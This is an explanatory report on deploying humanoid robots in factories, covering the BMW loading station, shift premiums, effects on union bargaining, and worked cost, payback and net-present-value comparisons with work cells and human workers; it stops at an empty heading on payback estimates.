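# Humanoid Robots in Factories: Cost, Shift Work and Labour Relations

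## Humanoid robots, factory retrofits and shift work

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine, roughly the size of a person, with arms and hands. It moves on legs or wheels, and its makers intend it for workplaces built for people. Boston Dynamics (2026), an American firm majority-owned by Hyundai, lists its Atlas robot at 1.9 metres and 90 kilograms. BMW Group describes AEON, the robot in its Leipzig pilot, as a human-like body that can move on wheels. The term may come to cover more kinds of machine. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects plenty of humanoids fifteen years from now that look like neither today's models nor people. As of December 2026, factories use humanoids mostly in pilots and small fleets.

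Makers of humanoid robots are addressing plant managers with manual jobs that have become costly or hard to staff. They promise that a robot can take over such a job without any rebuilding of the factory, and that it can work every shift. Avoiding a rebuild would set humanoids apart from older kinds of automation, while working every shift would put them in competition with people, which raises issues of wages, night work and unions.

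### One station, three ways to run it

At one station in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where metal panels become car bodies, a worker takes sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and sets them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in exact position. Industrial robots, jointed arms with six axes of movement, then weld the parts and feed them into the main line. The robot maker Figure, whose humanoid did the loading in a 2025 pilot, gives the requirements in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Each cycle takes 84 seconds, and loading may take up 37 of them. Each cycle needs three parts, each placed within 5 millimetres of its target. That is about 43 loads an hour, or some 340 loads and roughly a thousand parts in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

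The manager can keep people at the station and, if the plant needs more output, add a shift. An added shift gets more hours from equipment the firm already owns, with no engineering work. Workers can also use judgement, such as noticing a bent panel, and can move to another station when theirs stops. The firm must pay their wages every hour and keep finding people who will take the job.

A retrofit means rebuilding part of an existing factory so that specialised machines can do the work. Here the result would be a work cell, a station built around one or more fixed robots, with its own fixtures, conveyors, sensors and safety fence. Engineers would set an arm between the racks and the welding fixture and fit it with a gripper for these three parts. Picking parts from loose bins is awkward for such an arm, so they would also add racks that hold every part in a known position, or cameras that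 locate it. The fence keeps people away from the arm, which is fast and heavy. The firm gets years of fast, repeatable work, but it pays up front, loses production during the change, and may have to buy new tooling when a new car model has different panels.

The cobot, a robot arm built to work near people and usually slow and light, is an intermediate option. Camillo, in *Human-Robot Collaboration Quickens BIW Completion*, describes one in BMW's Munich body shop that hands metal pieces to an operator, who places them in the machines. The operator is still needed but has less to lift. However, Hannover Messe's *Moving Beyond the Niche of Light Assistance Tasks* (2026) reports that several makers are increasing the payload and speed of these arms.

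The manager can instead put a humanoid where the worker stood, to take the same parts from the same racks and set them on the same fixture. If it works, the firm avoids most of the rebuilding and owns or rents a machine that it can later move to a different job. But the machine may be slower than a trained worker or stop more often, and every later station depends on its output.

### Shifts and idle hours

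In a two-shift system, one crew might work from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. A three-shift system adds a night crew from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. A typical factory can run for 8, 16 or 24 hours a day, as Betancourt (2012) sets out in *A preliminary view of capital utilization* and the chapter after it. Of the 168 hours in a week, one shift from Monday to Friday covers 40, two cover 80 and three cover 120. To run through the weekend as well, a plant needs at least four crews, each working an average of 42 hours a week.

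Blast furnaces and oil refineries run day and night because stopping and restarting them is slow and expensive. A plant that welds or assembles separate parts can stop at the end of any shift and start again the next morning, and many do.

Betancourt notes that most business establishments operate only one shift, and separates unintended from intended idleness of equipment. Unintended idleness comes from events that managers did not expect, such as a lost order. Intended idleness is a matter of cost. If a firm needs 680 loads a day from stations like the one in Spartanburg, it can build two stations and staff both by day, or build one and staff it by day and in the evening. Building one saves a fixture and a set of welding robots, but the evening crew normally earns a shift premium, meaning extra pay for evening, night or weekend work. Where equipment is cheap and the premium high, two stations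 cost less, even though they stand idle for sixteen hours a day. People also dislike night work, and a plant may have no customers for the extra output.

Foss (1985), in *Changing utilization of fixed capital*, estimated that American businesses outside farming used their buildings and equipment for more hours a week in the 1970s than in the late 1920s, largely because multiple shifts had spread. The Federal Reserve's capacity utilization rate compares output with what plants could sustain on a realistic work schedule, rather than measuring these hours. The rate for manufacturing was 75.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (FRED, *Capacity Utilization*, 2026). A factory whose realistic schedule is a single shift can be close to 100 per cent while idle for two thirds of every weekday.

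Firms pay no night-shift premium for a robot, so once they have bought one, each extra hour costs little more than power, wear and supervision. This is true of both humanoids and fixed arms in work cells. Night work therefore favours both kinds of robot over human workers, but is not a reason to choose a humanoid over a fixed arm.

The benefit of running a robot overnight also depends on the rest of the line. If the robot loads the fixture while later stations still need workers who are off shift, the plant gains only a stock of welded parts, up to the limit of its storage space. Battery life matters less. Boston Dynamics says Atlas runs for four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and can swap its own batteries in three minutes.

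### The makers' claim and the specialists' reply

Makers argue for humanoid robots by pointing out that aisles, tools, benches and door handles already suit the human body. Figure's *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI* says engineers can either build one robot for the human environment or build environments for robots and end up with millions of robot types for as many tasks. Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged robot Digit, says in *Human-Centric Robotics* that driverless vehicles such as autonomous forklifts were useful, but the owner had to design or retrofit the whole warehouse around them. Boston Dynamics says Atlas can start work without the "extra bolted-down infrastructure or retrofitting" of other automation. The company says the charger runs from an ordinary 110- or 220-volt supply, customers can adapt the robot to a task in less than a day, and the robot needs no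 fence because it pauses when a person comes within a certain radius.

These are sales claims about a new product, and some need qualifying. A robot that pauses for passers-by loses time at a station beside a busy aisle, which matters when the cycle is only 84 seconds. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, is more cautious than the makers. It wrote in 2025 that a general-purpose robot of human form "could have an advantage" to the extent that people have shaped their surroundings for the human body. *Human-Humanoid Collaboration and Ergonomic Risk* (2026) compared six humanoids with an international standard for body measurement, and warns that robots of roughly human size can still differ a good deal from people in joint height and limb proportions. Makers rarely publish full dimensions, so a plant may have to check for itself whether a bench that suits its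 staff also suits the robot.

Builders of specialised machines argue that a task worth automating justifies a machine designed for it. *Beyond the humanoid hype* (Moulin, 2025) asks whether anyone would rather have a humanoid or a dishwasher do the dishes. Every joint, sensor and motor adds to a humanoid's price, even when the task doesn't need it. Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, while the welding arms at the Spartanburg station have six axes. Moulin then supposes that makers could build a humanoid as fast and agile as a worker, and cheaper. Even then, Moulin thinks, the owner could speed up the process further only by redesigning it, which would lead back to specialised machines.

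Chris Walti, the first head of Tesla's Optimus humanoid project, told Business Insider that most industrial tasks are highly repetitive and depend on speed, and that the human body did not evolve for such tasks (Tangermann, *Former Tesla Robotics Boss Casually Torches Elon Musk’s Vision*).

In Universal Robots' *Humanoids or purpose-built robots*, technical chief David Brandt argues that complexity multiplies the ways a machine can fail, and that a system that fails once in a hundred cycles is not fit to deploy. At the loading station, that failure rate would mean three or four bad loads in every eight-hour shift. Figure's target was correct placement more than 99 per cent of the time, so a robot that only just met it would fall short of Brandt's standard, or nearly so. Legs also create a safety problem, because a robot that has to balance can fall over when it stops, while an arm bolted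 to the floor stays in place.

These sources all have something to sell. Moulin runs Exotec, which makes warehouse robots, Universal Robots makes cobots, and Walti left Tesla and founded a company whose flat robots move pallets. Each side's concessions are probably a better guide than its advertising. Moulin accepts that humanoids have merit where tasks vary widely and the space suits human bodies, if costs drop and abilities improve. Agility Robotics calls fixed arms incredibly valuable and expects them to remain so, and BMW Group presents humanoids as a complement to its existing automation. *From Production Logistics to Smart Manufacturing* (2025) similarly sees a use for humanoids on shop floors designed around people, with buttons, levers and staircases, where simpler robots do not fit.

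The Spartanburg station's racks and fixture suit a person, which favours the makers, but the robot repeats the same 84-second task all day, which favours the specialists. Much then depends on whether the manager moves the humanoid to other work when a car model ends, which would make use of its generality. If it stays at a single fixture for years, it is a special-purpose machine with many joints it doesn't need.

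### A workforce that cannot strike

A union is an organisation through which workers negotiate with an employer as a group. In a strike, workers jointly refuse to work in order to press a demand. A collective agreement is the contract in which a union and an employer or group of employers settle pay, hours and conditions.

Workers at the loading station have bargaining power because the station stops without them. During a strike they lose wages and the firm loses output, so each side has a reason to settle before its losses exceed the concession. If machines keep loading, the firm loses less while the strikers lose just as much. Machines may weaken the workers' position even before they are installed, provided the union believes the firm could bring them in soon.

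Unions spend much of their effort on shift premiums, rest breaks and limits on night work, which exist because people tire and want their evenings. A plant that can run its night shifts with robots has less need to agree to these terms. TechRadar's *The robot never gets tired* takes its title from Hyundai's case for putting Atlas in factories. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reports that the company will start doing so in 2028. Figure goes further and predicts that the cost of labour will fall until it equals the price of renting a robot. If that happened, the rent would cap the wage for any job the robot could do equally well.

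Fixed robots have raised this question for decades, but humanoids could extend it to more jobs. A firm that wants to replace a worker with a work cell has to plan, pay for and build the cell, which takes time and gives the union warning. If a humanoid really needs no rebuilding, the firm could put one at almost any manual station at short notice. The balance between firm and union could therefore shift further if humanoids can work in factories without retrofits.

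It may not move far. If a line needs all forty of its stations and robots staff ten, it still stops when the people at the other thirty walk out. The technicians who keep the robots running can strike too. The robots' makers also say that the machines fill jobs nobody wants. Where a job would otherwise stay vacant, a robot replaces no one, though it may still weaken the case for raising the pay until somebody applies.

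### What kinds of evidence there are

A cost model of the loading station would calculate the cost per load from the robot's price, working life and hourly output, along with wages and the number of shifts. It can show which of these inputs affects the result most, but the result is only as accurate as the inputs, and for humanoids many of them are still forecasts.

Plant records are far more useful than demonstrations because they include hours, parts and the times when a person had to step in. Mikell Taylor, who directs robotics strategy at General Motors, told an industry panel in June 2026 that an 80 per cent success rate, though amazing in a laboratory, is a failure in production, Manufacturing Dive reported. But the company that publishes a record has usually sold or bought the robot, and results from a few months with engineers close by may differ from those in ordinary operation.

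Humanoids are too new to have left much of a record in wages or employment, so the evidence on labour is less direct. Economists use theory to work out what each side of a negotiation would accept if a strike no longer stopped production. Theory can predict the direction of a change and the conditions for it, but seldom its size. Statistical studies compare jobs and pay over time in regions, industries or firms that adopted many robots with those that adopted few. These studies come closest to measuring an effect, but their data mostly cover fixed arms, and humanoids may affect work differently.

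Reports of disputes, such as the Hyundai strike, and the texts of collective agreements record what unions demanded and what employers signed, sometimes before any humanoid robots had arrived. They are a poor guide to how common such conflicts are, because plants that introduce robots without a dispute seldom make the news.

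## How a firm compares a humanoid, a retrofit and another shift

A worker, a work cell and a humanoid get different amounts done in an hour, so a manager who compares their costs needs a common unit. The human-equivalent hour is the good output that one trained worker produces in an hour. A worker's cost per human-equivalent hour is the hourly wage plus benefits and payroll taxes, which the manager can look up. For a machine, the manager has to spread the purchase price over all the work it will do in its life, so the cost depends on forecasts of how long, how fast and how reliably it will run.

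### Cost per human-equivalent hour

The calculation starts from the installed cost, K. This is the machine's price plus the integration cost, meaning everything else the firm spends to make the machine work in its plant: engineering, tooling, safety equipment, software and lost production. A formula that banks also use for mortgages turns K into equal yearly payments:

yearly cost of capital = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

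Here n is the number of years the machine stays in use, and r is the yearly interest rate as a fraction, so that 10 per cent is 0.1. Interest belongs in the sum even when the firm pays cash, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. The manager then adds a year's maintenance, supervision and energy, and divides by the work done:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (capital + maintenance + supervision + energy) / (scheduled hours × availability × pace × share of good output)

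Availability is the share of scheduled hours when the machine is fit to work, and pace is its speed relative to a trained worker. The last term excludes scrapped or reworked parts. Because the terms are multiplied, moderate shortfalls compound quickly. A robot available for 85 per cent of its hours and working at 60 per cent of human pace produces 51 per cent of a worker's output, even if it never spoils a part.

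The figures in this example are invented. A humanoid costs $150,000 installed and lasts five years. At 10 per cent interest, the capital cost is $39,570 a year. Maintenance, at 10 per cent of the installed cost, adds $15,000 a year. For each shift the robot works, the firm also pays $9,000 a year for a share of a technician's time and $1,000 for energy. A shift is eight hours a day for 250 days, or 2,000 hours a year. The robot is available for 85 per cent of that time, works at 60 per cent of a worker's pace, and spoils no more parts than a worker does.

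On one shift, the robot costs $64,570 a year and supplies 1,020 human-equivalent hours, or about $63 each. A second shift adds another 1,020 hours but only $10,000 of cost, so the average falls to $37. A third shift lowers it to $28.

A worker in this example costs $45 an hour. Amtec's *The State of U.S. Manufacturing Wages (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), a staffing firm's summary of official data, puts average pay for American production workers in manufacturing at $30.10 an hour and benefits at about a third of total compensation, which gives a total of roughly $45.

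The firm could instead install a work cell for $600,000, with maintenance at 3 per cent and the same supervision and energy costs. If the station needs only one worker's output, the cell supplies 6,000 human-equivalent hours a year on three shifts, at about $24 an hour over ten years. If the plant has to scrap the cell after four years because of a model change, the cost rises to about $40 an hour. If the plant has enough volume to run the cell at twice human speed, the cost over ten years falls to $12 an hour.

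| Cost per human-equivalent hour (invented example) | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, before any shift premium | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Humanoid at 60 per cent of human pace | $63 | $37 | $28 |
| Humanoid at 30 per cent of human pace | $127 | $73 | $55 |
| Work cell, one worker's output, ten years | $63 | $34 | $24 |
| Work cell, one worker's output, scrapped after four years | $109 | $57 | $40 |
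| Work cell, twice human speed, ten years | $31 | $17 | $12 |

In a plant that runs only a day shift, a worker costs less than either machine unless volume is high enough to use the cell's speed. Running three shifts brings both machines well below $45 an hour, but whether the humanoid then costs less than a worker depends on its pace. At 30 per cent of human speed, it costs more even if it runs day and night. The cell is better suited than the humanoid to high volumes, but a short product life favours the humanoid. The cell can also be fast enough to make a night shift unnecessary. Running it at double speed on the day shift costs $31 an hour, compared with $34 for the same output at human speed over two shifts.

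A robot only has to work as fast as the station requires. At the BMW loading station in Spartanburg, loading may take up to 37 seconds of an 84-second cycle. If a worker could do it in 22 seconds, a robot at 60 per cent of that pace would need about 37 and would just fit. The line would lose no output, and unless the worker had used the spare seconds elsewhere, the robot's effective pace would be 100 per cent. In the example, its cost would then fall to $17 an hour on three shifts. If the robot took 45 seconds, every cycle would run late, and the firm would also be paying for idle welding robots.

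Availability can mislead in the same way. A robot out of service for 15 per cent of an eight-hour shift is missing for 72 minutes. At a stand-alone bench the firm loses only that robot's output, but at a station that feeds a line it needs a stand-in worker or a stock of finished parts, and the formula includes neither cost.

A fixed robot arm, like a humanoid, could make up for a slow pace by running day and night. Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, tested one on four real assembly jobs, including control cabinets and bus modules. They project that a two-armed version costing about $60,000 would produce 150 to 200 per cent of a worker's daily output. Because it would run for 24 hours to the worker's eight, its hourly pace would be only 50 to 67 per cent of the worker's. Assuming the same interest rate, service life, maintenance rate and supervision as for the humanoid, it would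 cost $13 to $17 per human-equivalent hour. That figure is optimistic, because the projection doubles a single arm's results and rests on at least 50 full runs of each job, far short of a year of production.

### Payback period and net present value

Firms often use the same numbers to calculate a payback period, the time until savings equal the initial outlay. On three shifts the humanoid replaces 3,060 hours of labour a year, worth $137,700 at $45 an hour. Maintenance, supervision and energy cost $45,000 of that. The remaining $92,700 a year pays back the $150,000 outlay in about 1.6 years. Payback takes 2.6 years on two shifts and would take 7.2 years on one shift, longer than the robot's five-year life.

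Net present value accounts for interest and for savings after the payback date. It discounts each future saving to its value today, adds the results and subtracts the outlay. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a dollar due in a year is worth about 91 cents now. The humanoid's net present value is about $201,000 on three shifts, $65,000 on two and minus $71,000 on one. It is zero when the machine's cost per human-equivalent hour equals the worker's, so both methods always give the same answer on whether the machine is cheaper than a worker.

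Payback period and net present value can rank two machines differently. The work cell on three shifts saves $222,000 a year and pays back in 2.7 years, more slowly than the humanoid, but it keeps saving money for ten years. To match its output, the firm would need two humanoids and would have to replace them after five years. Over the decade, the cell has a net present value of about $764,000, compared with about $653,000 for the humanoids. A firm that requires payback within two years would buy the humanoids, even though the cell has the higher net present value.

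Many firms ask for payback in two or three years. For a machine that lasts five years, a two-year limit requires a return of about 41 per cent a year, and a three-year limit about 20 per cent. Firms can borrow at much lower rates, but they set required returns above their cost of capital and seldom revise them, which partly explains the short limits. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses figures for both from companies' conference calls with investors. When the cost of capital moved by one percentage point, the required return moved by only about a quarter of a point, according to the summary in NBER's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a set of slides on the same data, gives the example of the software company Intuit, which in 2014 put its cost of capital at 9 or 9.5 per cent and required a return of 15 per cent.

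At a required return of 15 per cent, a five-year machine can take more than three years to pay back and still be worth buying, so high required returns do not fully explain a two-year rule. Distrust of forecasts probably explains much of the rest. If the humanoid works at 30 per cent of human pace, its yearly saving on three shifts falls from $92,700 to $23,850 and payback takes 6.3 years instead of 1.6. A manager who has seen such forecasts fail may accept only projects that leave room for a large error. The rule is crude because it applies the same limit to risky and safe projects.

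Forecasts of very short payback usually leave out some of the formula's terms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how fast AI could accelerate industrial growth, supposes that a $100,000 humanoid replaces a worker on $50,000 a year and works about five times as many hours. It would then earn $250,000 a year and pay for itself in less than six months. This assumes that the robot works almost every hour of the year, at least as fast as a person, and needs no upkeep. With the example's figures for availability, pace, maintenance and supervision, payback takes about sixteen months, provided the robot has useful work at night and on weekends.

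### Why plants leave machines idle

Many plants close in the evening, even though a second and third shift would make each machine much cheaper per hour of use. Economists began to study this in the 1960s, and *Multiple Shifts in the Pure Investment Decision* (Millán, 1974) surveys the early work. Robin Marris's pioneering 1964 study reported that British firms planned to leave equipment idle as a rational part of their investment decisions. Night and weekend work cost more, partly because the law restricted shift work by women and young people, and partly because workers disliked it and had trouble sleeping or finding transport. *Investment and the Optimal Idleness of Capital* (Winston and McCoy, 1974) turned the idea of planned idleness into a formal model of investment.

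Roger Betancourt and Christopher Clague simplified the choice in *Capital Utilization* (1981) by fixing the day's output and looking for the cheapest shift system that produces it. Running two stations by day takes the same hours of labour as running one station by day and in the evening. Evening work is therefore cheaper when the yearly cost of owning the second station is greater than the yearly premium for the evening crew.

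With one worker per station on $30 an hour, a 5 per cent evening premium costs $3,000 a year. At 10 per cent interest over ten years, a station costs about 16 per cent of its price each year, leaving maintenance aside. The firm should run evenings if the station is worth more than about $18,000. With a 30 per cent premium, the threshold rises to about $111,000. On this reasoning, a firm would run a station full of welding robots at night but leave a bench with hand tools idle. Betancourt, Clague and Panagariya (1984), in *Trade and Factor Prices in a Model of Capital Utilization*, let running hours vary continuously. In their model, a firm has to pay more for each less convenient hour, and it stops extending the day when the extra premium equals the capital cost saved.

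American data fit the prediction fairly well. Williams (1985), in *Shift work pay differentials and practices in manufacturing*, found that about a quarter of production workers in city factories worked late shifts in the early 1980s. The share was below 5 per cent in labour-intensive industries such as clothing and wooden furniture, and about half in capital-intensive ones such as cigarettes and glass containers. Shapiro (1996), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Variation in the Workweek of Capital*, reports that American manufacturing plants ran for an average of 97 hours a week between 1974 and 1992. Betancourt's finding that most establishments work a single shift can still be right, because Shapiro's average gives large plants more weight. These findings suggest that people were already running much of the expensive equipment well beyond the day shift.

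Millán argues that a fair comparison should let output change rather than hold it fixed, because a firm that can make goods more cheaply by running its plant longer may want to make more of them. Millán also shows that economies of scale can outweigh the cost of capital. If one large, fast installation is much cheaper per unit than a small one, firms will build the large one and run it by day. The work cell that runs at double speed on a single shift is an example. Winston adds that if a firm can easily choose between a plant with many machines and one with many people, more expensive capital may lead it to use fewer machines rather than run them longer.

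### What night workers cost

The premium varies widely by country and method of measurement. It is small in the United States, where MRA's *25 IPT Survey Executive Summary* (2025), based on a survey of employers, gives averages of $1.47 an hour for the second shift and $1.85 for the third, or 5 or 6 per cent of the average production wage. In the worked example, a night worker would cost about $47 an hour instead of $45.

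British premiums are several times larger. Withers (2025), in *Findings from the standby, call-out and shift pay 2025 study*, covers more than 60 organisations and reports premiums of 17 to 19 per cent for two-shift systems, about 22 per cent for three-shift systems and typically 30 to 35 per cent for night shifts. German law requires a reasonable supplement for night work. Courts generally treat 25 per cent of the hourly wage as reasonable, and 30 per cent for permanent nights, according to a staffing firm's guide, *Wage supplements for night work*. If a collective agreement sets a rate, that rate applies instead.

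Shift premiums are lower in earnings statistics. WageIndicator's *The Price of Non-Standard Hours* (2025) compared the monthly pay of shift workers in the European Union with that of similar workers who don't work shifts. In most combinations of country and industry the difference was small, often close to zero. Shift workers earned a premium more often in some industries, including manufacturing, and in several of these it exceeded 10 per cent in a number of countries. The survey data do not record how many shift hours each person worked, so the comparison mixes people on permanent nights with people who work an occasional evening. A plant can also use overtime to get more hours without hiring a crew, and for overtime the study could measure hourly pay. The average overtime premium was 19 per cent in 2018, but it was about 5 per cent in Germany, about 50 per cent in Finland and Sweden, and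 negative in the data for Greece.

Pay comparisons can also understate the cost of staffing a new night shift. *Compensating Differentials for Shift Work* (1990) found that people with low potential earnings by day are more likely to choose nights, so a night worker's pay may look ordinary even though it includes a real premium over what that person could earn by day. Shapiro puts the effective cost of employing people at night at least 25 per cent above the day rate, far more than employers' surveys show. In an online survey for *The Shift Premium*, Desiere and Walter (2025) asked night and shift workers to choose between a nine-to-five job at €15 an hour and a shift job at a random wage between €12 and €20. Even though they already worked such hours, they required significant premiums, especially for night and rotating shifts. Answers varied widely, so a firm may find a few willing night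 workers cheaply but has to pay enough to attract reluctant ones if it needs hundreds.

Biddle and Hamermesh (2026), in *The Twenty-four Hour Economy or Rolled-up Sidewalks*, found that about 15 per cent of American employees were at work around 11 p.m. in the 1970s, and that the share fell by about four percentage points over the next fifty years. The pay premium for night work was about three points higher after 2000 than before. Biddle and Hamermesh attribute much of the change to rising incomes, because people who can afford to avoid night work do so. If incomes keep rising, the case for using machines at night should strengthen. They also found that union members are much more likely to work at night than similar people in the same industry, so robots that took over night work would affect union members more than other workers.

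### What it is worth to remove the premium

A plant that already runs nights saves the night premium when robots take over, while a plant that avoids nights by owning a second station saves at most the cost of owning it. The gain from removing the premium is therefore the smaller of these two amounts.

Using robots to remove the night premium gains a firm little where equipment is cheap, because idle equipment costs little. The gain grows with the cost of the surrounding plant until it equals the premium, then stops growing. For example, a $20 million body line that needs ten workers on each shift costs about $3.3 million a year to own, at 10 per cent over ten years. A 30 per cent night premium for the ten workers costs $180,000 a year. Hardly any firm would leave the line idle at night to save that sum, so robots can save at most the same $180,000 by removing the premium.

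Robots on the night shift bring the largest gain in an expensive plant with only a few manual jobs left, when the firm can't staff the night at all. Too few people may be willing to work it, or the law or a collective agreement may forbid it. Robots at the remaining manual stations would then keep the whole line running for another eight hours a day, which would save the firm millions a year if it would otherwise have built a second line.

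Avoiding the night premium is also the smaller part of what a firm saves by using a robot at night. Once the firm has bought the example's humanoid for the day shift, adding a night shift costs $10,000 a year, or about $10 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $45 for a night worker even without the premium. The robot is cheap at night mainly because the firm has already bought it for the day shift, so it would be cheap even in a country with no night premium.

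The extra hours have value only if the plant can sell the output or close something else. In April 2026 the capacity utilization rate of US manufacturing was 2.4 percentage points below its average since 1972, according to Trading Economics' *US Manufacturing Output Rises Most in 14 Months* (2026). On average, plants could produce more on their existing schedules. A plant in that position gains little from a night shift of any kind. If it already owns two day stations, moving all the work to one saves only the resale value of the other.

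Maintenance limits running hours too. In a one-shift plant, technicians can repair a robot in the evening without losing production. In a three-shift plant, every repair takes up scheduled production time, so availability is likely to be lower. Wear may also depend on hours worked rather than years. Millán gives formulas in which depreciation and maintenance depend on elapsed time, and a version in which they rise with use. If a humanoid lasted 10,000 working hours, it would wear out in five years on one shift and in twenty months on three. If its maintenance also rose in proportion to its hours, the cost per human-equivalent hour would be about $58 on three shifts and $63 on one, so most of the benefit of night running would disappear.

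Nobody yet knows which assumption is more accurate for humanoids in factories. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the running costs of mobile robots, includes an estimate that standard service robots need yearly maintenance costing 10 to 20 per cent of their price, and that humanoids need more if they require a specialised technician. At 20 per cent, the example's humanoid would cost $33 an hour on three shifts instead of $28.

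A robot's night hours depend on the stations before it as much as on those after it, because a person or machine has to fill the racks it draws from. A firm that automates one station on an otherwise manual line still has to pay a night crew for the others. The saving comes all at once when the firm automates the last manual station on a stretch of line, so it is hard to credit to any single robot.

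### The value of being able to move the robot

The humanoid's hourly cost in the table is based on five years of work, which assumes that the firm finds the robot another job when a car model ends. The work cell's cost depends on how long the model lasts. It is $24 an hour if the cell is used for ten years and $40 if it is used for four, and the firm has to choose before it knows which will happen. Averaged over both outcomes, the cell is cheaper than the $28 humanoid only if the chance of early scrapping is below about 35 per cent. Even with the same wages and machines, a plant with stable products would choose the cell, and one that often changes its models would choose the humanoid.

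Economists describe this as a difference in reversibility. Abel and Eberly, in *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, extend investment theory to cases where a firm can sell equipment only for less than it paid. Under some conditions, such a firm neither buys nor sells. The wider the gap between the purchase and resale prices, the more cautious the firm must be, because a mistake costs more to undo. Most of a work cell's cost is engineering, fixtures and fencing made for one job, which are worth little elsewhere. A humanoid may not resell for much either, but a firm that moves it to another station doesn't need to sell it.

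The advantage is easy to exaggerate, because a firm can often reuse a cell's robot arms, controllers and safety scanners in the next cell. If the firm recovers $200,000 of the $600,000 after four years, the cost in the bad case falls from $40 to about $32, and the humanoid becomes the better choice only when the chance of early scrapping exceeds about 58 per cent. Moving a humanoid also costs money, because someone has to teach it the new task, perhaps fit different hands or grippers, and repeat the safety assessment. If each move took weeks of engineering, the humanoid would have much the same drawback as the cell. The advantage also depends on having another job for the robot, which a plant with a single product may not have.

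Workers are the easiest of the three to redeploy, at least within a plant. A worker can move to another station the same morning with little or no engineering, and a firm can end a night shift, though notice periods and severance pay may make that costly. Shapiro found that changes in night work made up more than 40 per cent of the rise and fall in production employment over the business cycle. A firm that staffs its nights with robots loses some of this flexibility, because the humanoid in the example costs about $39,600 a year in capital even when an order disappears and the robot sits idle.

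### The value of waiting

Even if a humanoid would be profitable now, a firm may do better to buy it next year. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm that can't undo an investment and keeps receiving new information should invest only when delay would cost more than the information it expects to gain is worth. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* considers investments that a firm could undo for free. Uncertainty would not affect their timing, and the manager would only compare this year's revenue with this year's cost of capital.

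Suppose first that a humanoid costs $150,000 now and is certain to cost $120,000 in a year and from then on. The firm needs the job done indefinitely and replaces its robot every five years. If it buys now, it pays $150,000 and gives up $15,000 in interest over the year. At the end of the year the robot has four years of work left and is worth about $100,000, given that a new one costs $120,000, so having it a year early has cost about $65,000. On three shifts the robot saves $92,700 in that year, so the firm should buy now. On two shifts it saves $56,800, so the firm should wait, even though buying today has a positive net present value. The expected fall in prices therefore delays purchases at the plants that would gain least, and plants that run day and night buy first.

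Uncertainty about performance is another reason to wait. Suppose a three-shift job will last five years whether it starts this year or next, and the humanoid's price will not change. The manager thinks the humanoid is equally likely to reach 60 per cent of human pace or only 30. The purchase is worth $201,000 at the faster pace and loses $60,000 at the slower one, so buying now is worth about $71,000 on average. If other firms' experience will show within a year which pace is right, the firm can wait and buy only if it is the faster one. The firm would give up a year of possible savings but avoid the loss, which makes waiting worth about $92,000 today.

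A pilot with two robots costs far less than a fleet and lets the manager see how the machine performs on the firm's own parts, which other plants' results may not show. Robot-as-a-service contracts, under which a firm rents robots by the hour or month with maintenance included, move much of the risk to the supplier. If the firm can cancel at short notice, the supplier bears the loss when prices fall or the robot proves slow. The supplier will probably charge for that risk, so a high rent for a new kind of robot may reflect expected price falls as well as the cost of the machine.

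These calculations assume that if the firm doesn't buy, it can keep people at the station at $45 an hour plus any premium. If it can't find those people, it loses output as well as savings while it waits, and at a station that feeds a whole line the lost output can be worth many times the wage. A manager with an empty night shift and unfilled orders has much less reason to wait than one who only wants to cut the wage bill.

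## Published price and payback estimates

Consultancies, market researchers and banks have published estimates of a humanoid's hourly cost starting at about $2, and payback periods from six months to six years. Few of these publishers give every input in the formula for cost per human-equivalent hour, but the missing ones can often be worked out from the rest.

### What humanoids cost in 2026

Chinese makers charge the lowest prices. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, sells its robots for about $25,000 on average at a gross margin of roughly 60 per cent, according to a Morgan Stanley report covered in CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). This implies that each robot costs about $10,000 to make. Unitree's G1 model sells for $13,500, Fortune (2026) reported in March. 1X, a Norwegian startup, charges $20,000 for its Neo, or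 $499 a month with a six-month commitment, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026). The rent would come to about $3 an hour if the robot worked one shift a day, but the Neo is a slow-moving robot for the home.

Robots for factories cost far more. In the same Fortune article, Bank of America estimates that Western makers spend $90,000 to $100,000 on each pilot-stage robot, and that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025. The second figure is higher than Unitree's average selling price, so it is probably for a larger or better-equipped machine. The investment bank William Blair puts the current cost of a unit at $100,000. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consultancy Roland Berger, treats entry-level and advanced robots as separate products. Its entry-level robot is 120 to 140 centimetres tall and suits simple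 tasks, while its advanced robot is the size of an adult and will still cost about three times as much in 2035. The price of a G1 is therefore a poor guide to the price of a robot that can load body panels.

American plants may not be able to rely on Chinese prices for long. The Federal Communications Commission must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, after national security agencies warned of spying, remote hijacking and dependence on foreign suppliers. Importers can still sell models it authorised earlier, and owners can keep the robots they have. The rule does not affect purchases by the federal government, and the Department of War can exempt particular models.

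The rule applies to robots from any foreign country, whatever the maker's nationality. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a robot passes the test if American components make up 65 per cent of component cost, a threshold due to rise to 75 per cent in 2029. Some robots assembled in America from Chinese parts could therefore fail. Roland Berger reports that trade controls already make critical components two to three times as expensive. Forecasts based on Chinese costs may therefore be wrong for American plants.

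### Estimates of payback

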